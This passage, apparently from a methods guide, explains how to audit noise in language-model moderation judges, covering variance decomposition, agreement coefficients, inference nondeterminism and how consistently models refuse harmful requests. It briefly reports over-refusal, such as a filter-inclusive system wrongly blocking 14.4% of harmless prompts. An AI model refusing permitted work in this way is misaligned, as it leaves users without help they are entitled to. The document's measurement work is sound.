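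The same work found that the share of pairs on which a model gets both versions right adds little to its separate accuracy on each version. One model was right on 95.5% of cases in one version and 92.0% in the other. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right in 87.9% of pairs, and the actual figure was 87.7%. A noise auditor learns more by comparing how often the judges remove each version and how often they disagree about it.

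### When to collect correct answers

These calculations don't require a correct answer, so Weerasooriya and colleagues could audit three million comments. But judges can all agree and still be wrong. In the same project, Democrats and Independents agreed more than any other pairing about what Republicans would find offensive, but neither group predicted Republicans' answers well.

Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, measure agreement and correctness separately on cases labelled by specialists. When agreement is low, they suspect an ambiguous policy or poor training. High agreement with low correctness suggests that everyone has misunderstood the same part of the policy. Correct answers are also worth collecting when the auditor has to choose which of several judges to keep, or to check that a remedy for noise has not made the judges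 share a mistake.

Correct answers are easy to get for clear cases, and they catch this kind of shared mistake. They are hardest to get for cases where judgments are noisiest. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, human evaluators chose the better decision when two models disagreed about Bluesky posts, and their kappa was only 0.27. One expert's answer on such posts is little more than another judge's opinion, so it is better to ask several experts and keep all their answers. Meta sometimes has two people review a sampled item and a third settle any disagreement. That produces a usable label, but an auditor should also keep the first two answers, because the disagreement between them measures human noise.

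### Yes or no, three categories, or a score

The simplest scale for policy decisions has two answers, such as remove or keep. It matches what happens to the post, so every disagreement changes an outcome. It doesn't show how close a decision was, but asking the model about the same post repeatedly recovers some of that information. A post that the model removes six times in ten is a closer decision than one it removes every time.

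If the answer scale has a middle category for borderline cases, judges also have to decide how doubtful a case must be to belong there. Verma and colleagues had judges score each aspect of an answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.5 in 12% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 in 28%. In the two pairs of judges for which the paper gives full counts, about 95% and 97% of disagreements involved a 0.5.

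In the less consistent of those pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B disagreed on about 30% of verdicts, but gave opposite verdicts of 0 and 1 on only 0.9%. The published counts imply that they disagree on about 3% if 0.5 counts as a pass and about 27% if it counts as a failure. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether to give a 1 or a 0.5, and whether that matters depends on how a 0.5 is treated. (Merging categories has a similar effect on counts of refusal flips.) Verma and colleagues recommend keeping all three levels because a 0.5 carries information about uncertainty. That is reasonable for storing the data, but the auditor should also report how much disagreement remains once each verdict is converted into an action.

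Safety classifiers have the same difficulty. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, built Qwen3Guard to label content as safe, controversial or unsafe. To find controversial training examples, the team trained strict and loose versions of the classifier and looked for texts on which they disagreed. The controversial label thus partly reflects disagreement between classifiers, and someone still has to decide whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. When "controversial" counts as unsafe, the largest model's F1 score (out of 100) is 68.9 on the ToxicChat test and 91.4 on the Aegis test. When it counts as safe, the scores are 82.8 and 76.0. The two tests evidently use different thresholds for unsafe content. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) objects that users must accept or reject the whole controversial group at once, although a platform might want to be strict about violence and relaxed about politics.

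A middle category is easiest to defend when it leads to its own action. If the platform sends doubtful posts to a human moderator, "refer" is a third decision, and disagreement about it has consequences. But if the platform can only remove or keep posts, labeling one "partly violating" just delays the decision.

Numerical scores allow more of this kind of disagreement. Suppose two models rank threatening posts in the same order of severity, but one gives a 5 wherever the other gives a 7. They differ only in how they use the scale. That is harmless if the platform uses the scores only to decide which posts moderators read first, and each model has its own queue. But if the platform removes every post that scores 6 or more, whichever model gave the score, this level noise affects which posts it removes.

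The range of the scale can also matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve people score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models' averages were closest to the people's on the 0–5 scale and furthest on the 0–10 scale. In a larger test without people, each model's toxicity scores, converted to a common range, stayed much the same across scales, but its scores for the quality of open-ended answers did not. Some of that inconsistency may be occasion noise, since the models ran at temperature 1.

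When a cutoff turns scores into labels, only score differences that cross the cutoff change the label. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had GPT-4.1 score texts from 0 to 10 on six features and then turned the scores into yes-or-no labels. Under one criterion, a text was unsafe if its score for offensive wording was above 2, so a change from 2 to 3 would reverse the label but a change from 7 to 8 would not. An auditor should therefore apply the platform's real cutoff before counting disagreements.

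Asking a yes-or-no question about each part of the rule is often a better way to get more detail. Zhang and colleagues found that a model can do well on a combined label but poorly on one of its parts. On a dataset from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 95% of the texts that the original label marked as unsafe. It caught only 43% of the texts that gave practical guidance for causing harm, according to labels derived from GPT-4.1's scores. For the rule against threats, the auditor could ask in separate calls whether a post expresses an intention to harm someone and whether it has an identifiable target. If two models agree on both points but disagree about removal, the rule probably doesn't make clear how the two points combine.

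## Calculating level, pattern and occasion noise

Suppose the platform with the rule against threats audits its three models, A, B and C, on four posts. Case 1 is an explicit threat to burn down a neighbour's house. Case 2 is a comment to a friend, "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending." Case 3 is the reply to the councillor, and case 4 is a complaint about parking. The table shows how often each model removes each post. We assume for now that these rates are exact.

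| Case | A | B | C | Average | System | Occasion | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1433 | 0.1067 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.475 | 0.1225 | 0.0758 | 0.0467 |

The last three columns are variances, which the next few paragraphs derive.

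### Splitting the total

If a removal counts as 1 and a keep as 0, and p is the chance that a given judge removes a given case, then the average decision is p. A removal is 1 − p above the average and a keep is p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variance is 0 if the judge always decides the case the same way, and is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

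A user does not know which model will rule on a post, or which of its calls will produce the ruling. If m is the average of p over the three judges, a randomly chosen judge removes the post with probability m. The variance of the decision is then m(1 − m), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for case 2. The average variance over the four cases is 0.1225, and system noise is the square root of this, 0.35.

Occasion noise is the variation that remains when the same judge decides the same case again. For case 2, the three values of p(1 − p) are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.1433. The average over all four cases is 0.0758.

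The rest, which is the average of (p − m)², comes from differences between the judges' rates. For case 2 that is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.1067. The two parts always add up to the total, m(1 − m). The average of (p − m)² equals the average of p² minus m², and the average of p(1 − p) equals m minus the average of p², so their sum is m − m².

The variance between judges splits further into level noise and pattern noise. Over the four cases, A removes 62.5% of posts, B 37.5% and C 42.5%. These rates are 15 points above, 10 points below and 5 points below the overall average of 47.5%. As proportions, the squared differences average 0.0117, which is the square of level noise.

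Stable pattern noise is the variation between judges that their overall strictness doesn't explain. Judge C removes content 5 percentage points less often than the average judge. The judges remove case 2 50% of the time on average, so based on strictness alone, we would expect C to remove it 45% of the time. C removes it 10% of the time, a difference of −0.35. The table shows this difference for every judge and case.

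| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.30 | +0.25 |
| 4 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

The average of the twelve squares is 0.0350. Every row and column adds up to zero, so the squares split with nothing left over:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

0.1225 = 0.0117 + 0.0350 + 0.0758

The equation in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book has only two terms on the right-hand side because their pattern noise includes occasion noise, as *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains when applying the equation to cancer treatment. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses "noise" only for occasion noise and calls everything that stays constant for a judge across occasions "bias".

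In the example, occasion noise makes up 62% of the total variance, stable pattern noise 29% and level noise 10%. The standard deviations (0.28, 0.19 and 0.11) do not add up to the total of 0.35, and comparing them makes the differences look smaller. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of models for German public services, three judge models scored the same answers. The standard deviation between judges was 2 to 4 times that within one judge over ten runs, and the variance was about 5 to 17 times as large.

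Doubling these variances gives the chance that two decisions on the same case differ. If the judge is drawn at random each time, so that the same judge can come up twice, the decisions differ 2 × 0.1225 = 24.5% of the time. The chance is 2 × 0.0758 = 15.2% if the same judge makes both decisions, and 29.2% if two different judges make them.

Cases 1 and 4 contribute a sixth of the stable pattern noise although all the judges agree on them. A is 15 points stricter than average, which would mean removing case 1 in 115% of runs. Because that is impossible, the calculation records a difference in pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, avoids this by adding up effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. This requires a more elaborate model, because the log-odds of a rate of exactly 0 or 1 are infinite. The sum of level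 and stable pattern noise is 0.0467 however it is divided between them.

Pattern noise should not include real differences between cases. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) first defines it as the standard deviation of the cases' average labels. In the example, that would be 0.356, almost all of it because case 1 is a threat and case 4 is not. The paper points out this problem, noting that with 60 plausible sentences, 40 implausible ones and perfect agreement, the measure is 0.49. Its alternative is to calculate the standard deviation of labels within each case, and then the standard deviation of those figures. This is zero under perfect agreement, but also zero if the judges split evenly on every case, so an auditor should not use either measure.

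### Why one run per case is not enough

In the sentencing study, each judge saw each card only once, so nobody can separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise in its results. More cards would not have solved this. Suppose judges rule on a thousand borderline posts. They might each have a fixed ruling on every post, with a random half of those rulings being removals, or they might in effect toss a coin for every ruling. A single run would produce the same kind of table in both cases, with the same average disagreement. A second run would distinguish them, because the fixed rulings would repeat exactly, while about half of the coin-toss rulings would change.

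With one run, the example would yield only the sum of stable pattern noise and occasion noise, 0.1108. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 grant application reviews, separates level noise but discusses pattern and occasion noise together. Anand (2026) writes in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor."

The repeats also have to be new calls to the model. When Anand first collected repeated judgments, the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored responses, so 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies and occasion noise appeared to be zero. Checking that each response had its own identifier revealed the copies.

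### Correcting for a limited number of repeats

Treating a p estimated from ten calls as exact underestimates occasion noise on average. A judge with a true removal rate of 50% has a p(1 − p) of 0.25. If the auditor makes just two calls, they agree half the time, giving an observed rate of 0 or 1 and an estimated variance of 0. The other half of the time, the estimated variance is 0.25, so the average estimate is 0.125, half the true value. With R repeats, the average estimate is (R − 1)/R of the true value, and multiplying by R/(R − 1) corrects the bias. If the rates in the example come from ten repeats, occasion noise² becomes 0.0758 × 10/9 = 0.084.

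Luck has the opposite effect on differences between judges, making them look larger. Two identical judges who each remove a post half the time might remove it four times and six times in ten calls. In the example, luck gives each observed rate an average variance of 0.0843 / 10 = 0.0084. Because the rates are measured from the average of only three judges, two-thirds of that variance, or 0.0056, is included in the part due to judges. Subtracting it reduces that part from 0.0467 to 0.0410.

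| Part of noise (squared) | Rates taken as exact | Corrected for ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.0117 | 0.0103 |
| Stable pattern | 0.0350 | 0.0308 |
| Occasion | 0.0758 | 0.0843 |
| System | 0.1225 | 0.1253 |

Before rounding, the corrected parts add up to the total. The corrections are modest with ten repeats and large with two. They can also make an estimate negative, in which case the usual practice is to report it as zero, meaning "too small to detect".

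These figures still describe only these four posts. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to noise. A removes more than B on these four posts, but judges who disagree this much about single posts would often have different averages over any four posts by chance. If the auditor treats the posts as a sample of all traffic and subtracts that chance variation too, the estimate of level noise falls to zero, and all the difference between judges counts as pattern noise. An audit needs many more than four cases to establish that one model is stricter in general.

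### Generalizability theory

Audits often vary more than the judge and the occasion. The platform might also try several wordings of its prompt with each model. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational testing, splits the variance among any number of sources, with a component for each source and each combination of sources. A "G-study" estimates these components. A "D-study" uses them to predict how precise an average would be with different numbers of prompts, models or runs.

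Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a simulated example. Three models score 120 written requests from language learners on a scale from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. Real differences between the responses have a variance of 1.089. If q is the number of prompts, m the number of models and r the number of runs, the noise in the ranking of the responses has a variance of:

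0.052/q + 0.154/m + 0.072/(q × m) + 0.108/(q × m × r)

The first term is stable pattern noise from prompts, the second is stable pattern noise from models, the third comes from particular pairs of prompt and model, and the last is occasion noise. More runs reduce only the last term. The generalizability coefficient is the real variance divided by the real variance plus the sum of these four terms. The dependability coefficient also counts differences in overall strictness as noise.

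| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per response | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Four calls spread over two prompts and two models do better than five calls to one model with one prompt. Dependability is the relevant column for policy decisions, because a stricter model removes more posts even if it ranks them in the same order. Kishore chose the components for illustration, so the table shows how the method works rather than how real models behave.

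*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the method to real yes/no safety ratings. Three models judged 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark and rated 94% of them safe on average. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences in how they treated particular responses for 16.7%, and differences in how they reacted to the prompt wording for 12.4%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

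Messing's percentages, including the 44% for level noise, describe the variance of the average safety rating over the whole benchmark, not the noise in a single response's rating. Averaging over many responses and runs almost eliminates occasion noise, but a user whose post gets one ruling is exposed to all of it. Messing reports that variation between runs was large for individual responses.

Adding cases has its own limit when the aim is to compare AI systems, because if a judge favors some systems over others, more questions only reproduce that preference more precisely. Anand split the variance of 350,000 judgments in which models scored the answers of up to 59 AI systems. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, one current model as judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions, while five judges could reach it with 30 questions.

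The number of judges required depends heavily on the setup. It was 25 when Anand also included a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. One judge was enough when the task was choosing the better of two answers instead of giving a score. An auditor therefore can't copy the number from someone else's study, and should run a small pilot with the actual prompts and models.

Most of these designs aim for a precise average, which doesn't require repeats, but a noise audit needs at least two repeats per case to measure occasion noise. Beyond that, adding cases usually helps more than adding repeats. For posts like the four in the example, three repeats on 1,000 posts would give an interval for average occasion noise about a third narrower than ten repeats on 300 posts, with 3,000 calls either way. Ten repeats are still useful for identifying which posts have the most occasion noise.

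### Variance components in CyclicJudge

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and score all the answers. On MT-Bench, each model answered 80 questions ten times, and the answers were scored from 1 to 10. On MindEval, 50 simulated mental health conversations were run five times each and scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the noise in a single score, as variances, for each model that wrote answers.

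| Answers by | MT-Bench: level | MT-Bench: remainder | MindEval: level | MindEval: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.947 | 1.486 | 0.523 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.503 | 1.130 | 0.280 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.339 | 0.564 | 0.132 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.427 | 0.830 | 0.155 | 0.061 |

Level noise makes up 31% to 40% of the noise on MT-Bench and 39% to 80% on MindEval. The rest combines stable pattern noise and occasion noise, which can't be separated because each judge scored each answer only once. The level figures already include a correction like the one for ten repeats, but it is tiny because each judge scored hundreds of answers.

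Zhu and colleagues emphasize a much higher figure for MT-Bench, where differences between judges' averages account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's overall score when one judge scores one answer to each question. Both figures are correct, because the higher one describes a score averaged over many questions. For Claude's answers, averaging over 80 questions reduces the remaining variance from 0.830 to about 0.010, but level noise stays at 0.427 because the same judge scores every question. Level noise therefore makes up most of the noise in benchmark scores even where it is a minority of the noise in each decision.

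The proposed remedy is to rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five scores per question on MT-Bench, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of simulated trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation makes the average fairer, but it doesn't help a user whose post happens to go to the strictest model.

A judge's strictness can also depend on the material. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. If a platform corrected for a model's strictness on threats and applied the same correction to another rule, it could make the model's decisions on that rule worse.

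### Kappa, alpha and rare removals

Many studies summarize disagreement with a single coefficient instead. Cohen's kappa, for two judges, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept its own removal rate but chose posts at random. Fleiss' kappa does the same for several judges, using their pooled removal rate. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It also handles missing decisions and numerical scores, and for complete yes/no data on many cases it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

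These coefficients in effect compare noise with the differences between cases, so they depend on how varied the cases are. In a large sample with the same mix as the four example posts, Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.42. With only posts like cases 2 and 3, it would be −0.18, even though the judges would behave the same way.

The problem is most serious when nearly all decisions are the same, as they usually are in moderation. Suppose two models rule on 1,000 posts and disagree on ten, with each removing five that the other keeps. The table compares the results when each model removes 10 posts in total and when each removes 500. It includes Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently to avoid this problem.

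| Measure | Each removes 10 | Each removes 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 99% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Chance that the other model also removes a removed post | 50% | 99% |

With rare removals, chance agreement is 98.02%, which leaves less than two percentage points for judges to improve on chance, so a few posts can change kappa substantially. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) reports this problem with five models that labelled requests for malicious code. The models agreed 98.9% of the time on a set of 320 prompts that all received the same majority label, but kappa was uninformative. If only one of two judges uses the rarer label, kappa is zero however often they agree, as happened with some of the human labels in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). If neither judge uses it, the formula divides zero by zero.

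Some researchers respond by relying on AC1. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), for example, treats a related coefficient, AC2, as the more faithful measure of agreement. That is reasonable if the question is how often two decisions match. But in the first column of the table, half of the posts that one model removes would have stayed up under the other. The low kappa reflects that problem, and the AC1 of 0.99 does not show it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. This is better than choosing one coefficient, and reporting the underlying counts is better still.

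A high coefficient can also leave out some sources of disagreement. In Kishore's simulation, Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs of one model and prompt was typically 0.93, while the generalizability coefficient for a single score was 0.74. Alpha compared only the runs, so it could not reflect disagreement between models or prompts.

### Figures and intervals to report

Flip rates should be reported with the number of repeats. In the example, the expected share of judge-and-case combinations with more than one decision is 15% with two repeats, 30% with five and 36% with ten, because additional repeats reveal rarer changes of decision. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, calls this share the "waver fraction" and uses "flip rate" for the share of pairs of runs that differ, which stays at about 15% regardless of the number of repeats. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs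 and a published interval.

The auditor can calculate a 95% interval with the bootstrap. This involves drawing cases at random from the audit, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, then recalculating the figures. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the decisions on a case have to stay together, since thirty rulings on one post provide little information about other posts. With 200 posts in the same proportions as the example, the 24.5% disagreement rate would have an interval of roughly 21% to 28%. If the audit oversamples borderline posts, the auditor should resample within each stratum and keep the weights.

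Resampling cases covers only uncertainty about cases. That is enough if the platform uses only these three models and their prompts, but not for a claim about language models in general, where a larger sample of cases makes the mistake worse. Messing had three models, each with five prompts, score pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. He then tested 95% intervals based on one model and one prompt. With 2,000 pairs, the intervals contained the average over all the models and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for a single model and prompt. Three models are also too few to estimate how much models in general differ. In Kishore's example, the interval for the variance in strictness between models runs from 0.02 to 4.1.

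An audit of policy decisions should report:

- how many cases, judges, prompts and repeats it used, and how it chose and weighted the cases
- each judge's removal rate, and the number of answers that gave no decision
- how often two decisions on the same case differ, both for the same judge and for different judges
- level, stable pattern and occasion noise as variances, corrected for the number of repeats
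- a 95% interval for each of these noise figures, with a statement of whether it applies only to the judges tested
- any agreement coefficient next to raw agreement and the counts of each combination of decisions

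## Repeating the same case to measure occasion noise

To measure occasion noise, an auditor gives a judge the same case several times and counts how often the decision changes. This takes little effort with a language model, but the result can easily be misleading. The repeats may differ in something that should have stayed fixed, such as the model version. When the model answers in free text, some apparent changes may also come from the grader that labels the answers.

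### Keeping the judge the same

The auditor fixes the model version, the prompt and the settings before the first call. The version is the hardest to control, because the name that software uses to call a model is often an alias for the newest version. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports tests of nine production models in August 2026, and only one of the nine names referred to a permanent version. Anyone who repeats the tests with the other eight names will get whatever versions the companies serve at the time.

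Some APIs report the exact model version with each response. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) accessed one of its models through an alias and did not log the version in its main runs. A stability check on the same day logged the same version for all 2,250 responses. An unannounced version change during the main runs is therefore unlikely, but without a log it can't be ruled out.

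The repeated runs should use the same settings as the live platform. An auditor who tests at temperature 0 learns little about the noise on a platform that runs at temperature 1.

Each repeat also needs a new conversation, because earlier turns can change a decision. Jordan asked the nine models 60 questions that each called for a critical verdict on some type of institution. All nine were less likely to give the verdict after first answering a harmless factual question on the same topic, with drops ranging from 4 to 35 percentage points. GPT-5 mini gave the verdict 46% of the time in a new conversation and 11.5% of the time after the harmless question.

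For every call, the auditor should log:

- the date and time, and the model version that the API reports
- the full prompt, the temperature, the seed and the limit on length
- the complete answer, with its identifier (which exposes stored copies like the ones that misled Anand)
- why the answer ended: the model finished, reached the length limit, ran into a filter or returned an error
- the grader's version, prompt and label, if there is a grader

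The reason each run ended matters because a technical error can be mistaken for a refusal. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused at random 42% of the time. The later version withdraws the figure because the "refusals" were errors from an overloaded API.

Responses stopped by a provider's own filter are harder to classify. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen prompts and answers for harmful content, and counted these stops as blocks. By that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly blocked 14.4% of the harmless prompts in one test. Without the filter's stops, the figure was 3.5%. A user who gets no answer may not care which component was responsible. The auditor should count filter stops if the filter is part of the system under audit, and report them separately either way.

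### Varying one circumstance at a time

With the judge fixed, the auditor can vary circumstances that should make no difference. Three are worth trying.

The random seed is the number the software uses to generate its random draws. If every repeat uses the same seed, the answers may be identical, which would hide the noise. The auditor should use a different seed for each repeat, or leave the seed unset if the platform automatically picks a new one each time.

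The order of cases should not affect decisions when each post has its own conversation. It can still distort an audit that sends the first post ten times, then the second post ten times, because the effects of a temporary fault would be concentrated in a few posts. It is better to run through the whole list, shuffling it before each repeat. If the platform puts several posts in one prompt to save money, order does affect the decisions, and the auditor should test it with the platform's own grouping.

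Time of day can matter because servers are busier at some hours than others. Suppose the auditor sends the reply to the councillor 50 times at night and 50 times in the afternoon. If the true removal rate is 60% at both times, chance alone will often produce a gap of 10 points, and a gap above 19 points about one time in twenty. The auditor can therefore detect only a large effect with one post, but can detect a small one by repeating the comparison over hundreds of posts. Any effect counts as occasion noise, because no policy sets stricter rules for the afternoon.

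### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software makes no random draws, so changing the seed should have no effect. The answers can still differ because of how computers add numbers.

A computer stores each value with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101, because 100.8 rounds up. Language models use more digits, but they add so many numbers for each token that the order of the additions slightly affects the final scores.

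The order changes because servers process many users' requests in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chips divide up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores when batched with three others than with thirty. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), differences in the last digit can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are close.

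Identical requests can produce different outputs primarily because server load varies, and with it the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together. This finding comes from a 2025 analysis by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, as quoted by the blogger Willison. The calculation usually gives the same result every time for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request joins. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws on the same analysis and calls incomplete the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Time of day is worth testing because server load can change with it.

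Mixture-of-experts models can have a further cause of variation. Each token goes to a few of many sub-networks, which have limited capacity. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of sub-network can depend on the other requests in the batch.

This can happen at every token of a long answer but only once in a one-word ruling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across hardware set-ups even with random sampling turned off. At the number precision that produced the most variation, the standard deviation of accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points for two models that write out long reasoning and under 3 points for two that do not.

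Serving software can avoid the problem by calculating the same way for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such system. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested the idea on 55 prompts whose labels had changed with the batch in earlier runs of three small models. 22 labels changed again with standard software, but no labels or answer text changed with the batch-independent version.

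Batching seems to be a small source of noise for most models. Across 15 models, Kadadekar found that it changed between 0% and 2.4% of safety labels. The models whose wording changed most often with the batch also had the most label changes (a correlation of 0.91), so an auditor can use changes in wording as an early warning. Customers of a commercial API usually cannot choose the serving software, and have to measure this variation along with the rest. (Turning random sampling off also does nothing to make a borderline ruling less arbitrary.)

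### 876 harmful requests, twenty answers each

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how consistently four models refuse harmful requests. Larsen took 491 requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard collections. All were plain requests, without tricks to get around the model's training. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

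The table shows the flip rates at each temperature and overall.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

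The last column, which Larsen emphasizes, is a worse measure of occasion noise than the other columns. A platform normally runs a model at one temperature, so a model at temperature 0 and the same model at temperature 1 are two different judges. The last column mixes differences between these judges with variation within each one. It also covers 20 answers instead of five, which raises any flip rate.

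Llama's flip rate was more than four times as high at temperature 1 as at 0, while Qwen 3's hardly changed above 0.3. Because temperature affects models so differently, an auditor can't estimate the noise at one temperature by scaling the noise measured at another.

Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this type. On average, the most common label covered only 57% of the 20 answers to each. Larsen called a request unstable if its most common label covered less than 80% of the answers. By that definition, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models may have had no clear rule on whether quoting a book counts as harm. A collection with fewer copyright requests would probably have produced much lower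 flip rates.

The flip rate also depends on how partial compliance is counted. With three separate labels, the average flip rate over all 20 answers is 24.9%. It falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. More than half of the unstable requests therefore switched only between partial compliance and refusal. The right way to count partial compliance depends on the policy. A partial answer about making a weapon may be as bad as a full one, while a one-line quotation from a novel is probably harmless.

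### How many repeats are enough

Larsen also asked how many answers it takes to find a model's usual decision. For Llama, Larsen drew a few of the available answers at random and checked whether their most common label matched the full set's. This part of the study used a different grader, Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how often the labels matched when the full set was the five answers at one temperature.

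| Temperature | One answer drawn | Three answers drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When Larsen pooled all 20 answers across temperatures, a single answer matched the full set 92.5% of the time, a sample of three 95.1%, five 96.3% and ten 97.8%. Larsen recommends collecting one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more than three at high temperatures, and ten when pooling across temperatures.

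These recommendations are reasonable for a benchmark that needs one label per request, but they are too optimistic for difficult cases. Most of the requests were easy, which keeps the averages high. The smaller samples were also compared with the full set they were drawn from, which raises agreement. Five answers are unreliable when a decision is close. If a model removes the reply to the councillor 60% of the time, the majority of five calls will be "keep" about 32% of the time. Getting a "remove" majority with 95% probability takes around 65 calls.

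A few repeats of many cases are enough to measure average occasion noise, but they often miss rare changes in the decision on a single case. If a model reverses its usual decision on one call in twenty, five repeats will all agree 77% of the time, and ten will all agree 60% of the time. A practical compromise is to repeat every case five times, then make 50 or more new calls on the few cases where the exact rate matters.

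### Larger and more recent models

Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Results from 2026 show that larger commercial models also change their decisions, although no study has repeated Larsen's design on them.

Jordan's data come closest to a measurement of occasion noise. Jordan gave six commercial models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, thousands of prompts from public test sets. Each time a model refused a prompt outside the most harmful group, Jordan repeated the prompt in four new conversations. This produced 18,072 answers, four for each of 4,518 combinations of model and prompt. In at least 399 combinations (9%), the new answers included both a refusal and a different kind of response. Jordan used two graders and counted an answer only when they agreed, so one grader's mistake could not make the answers appear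 to differ. The 9% covers only prompts that the model had already refused once, so the rate for all prompts would be different.

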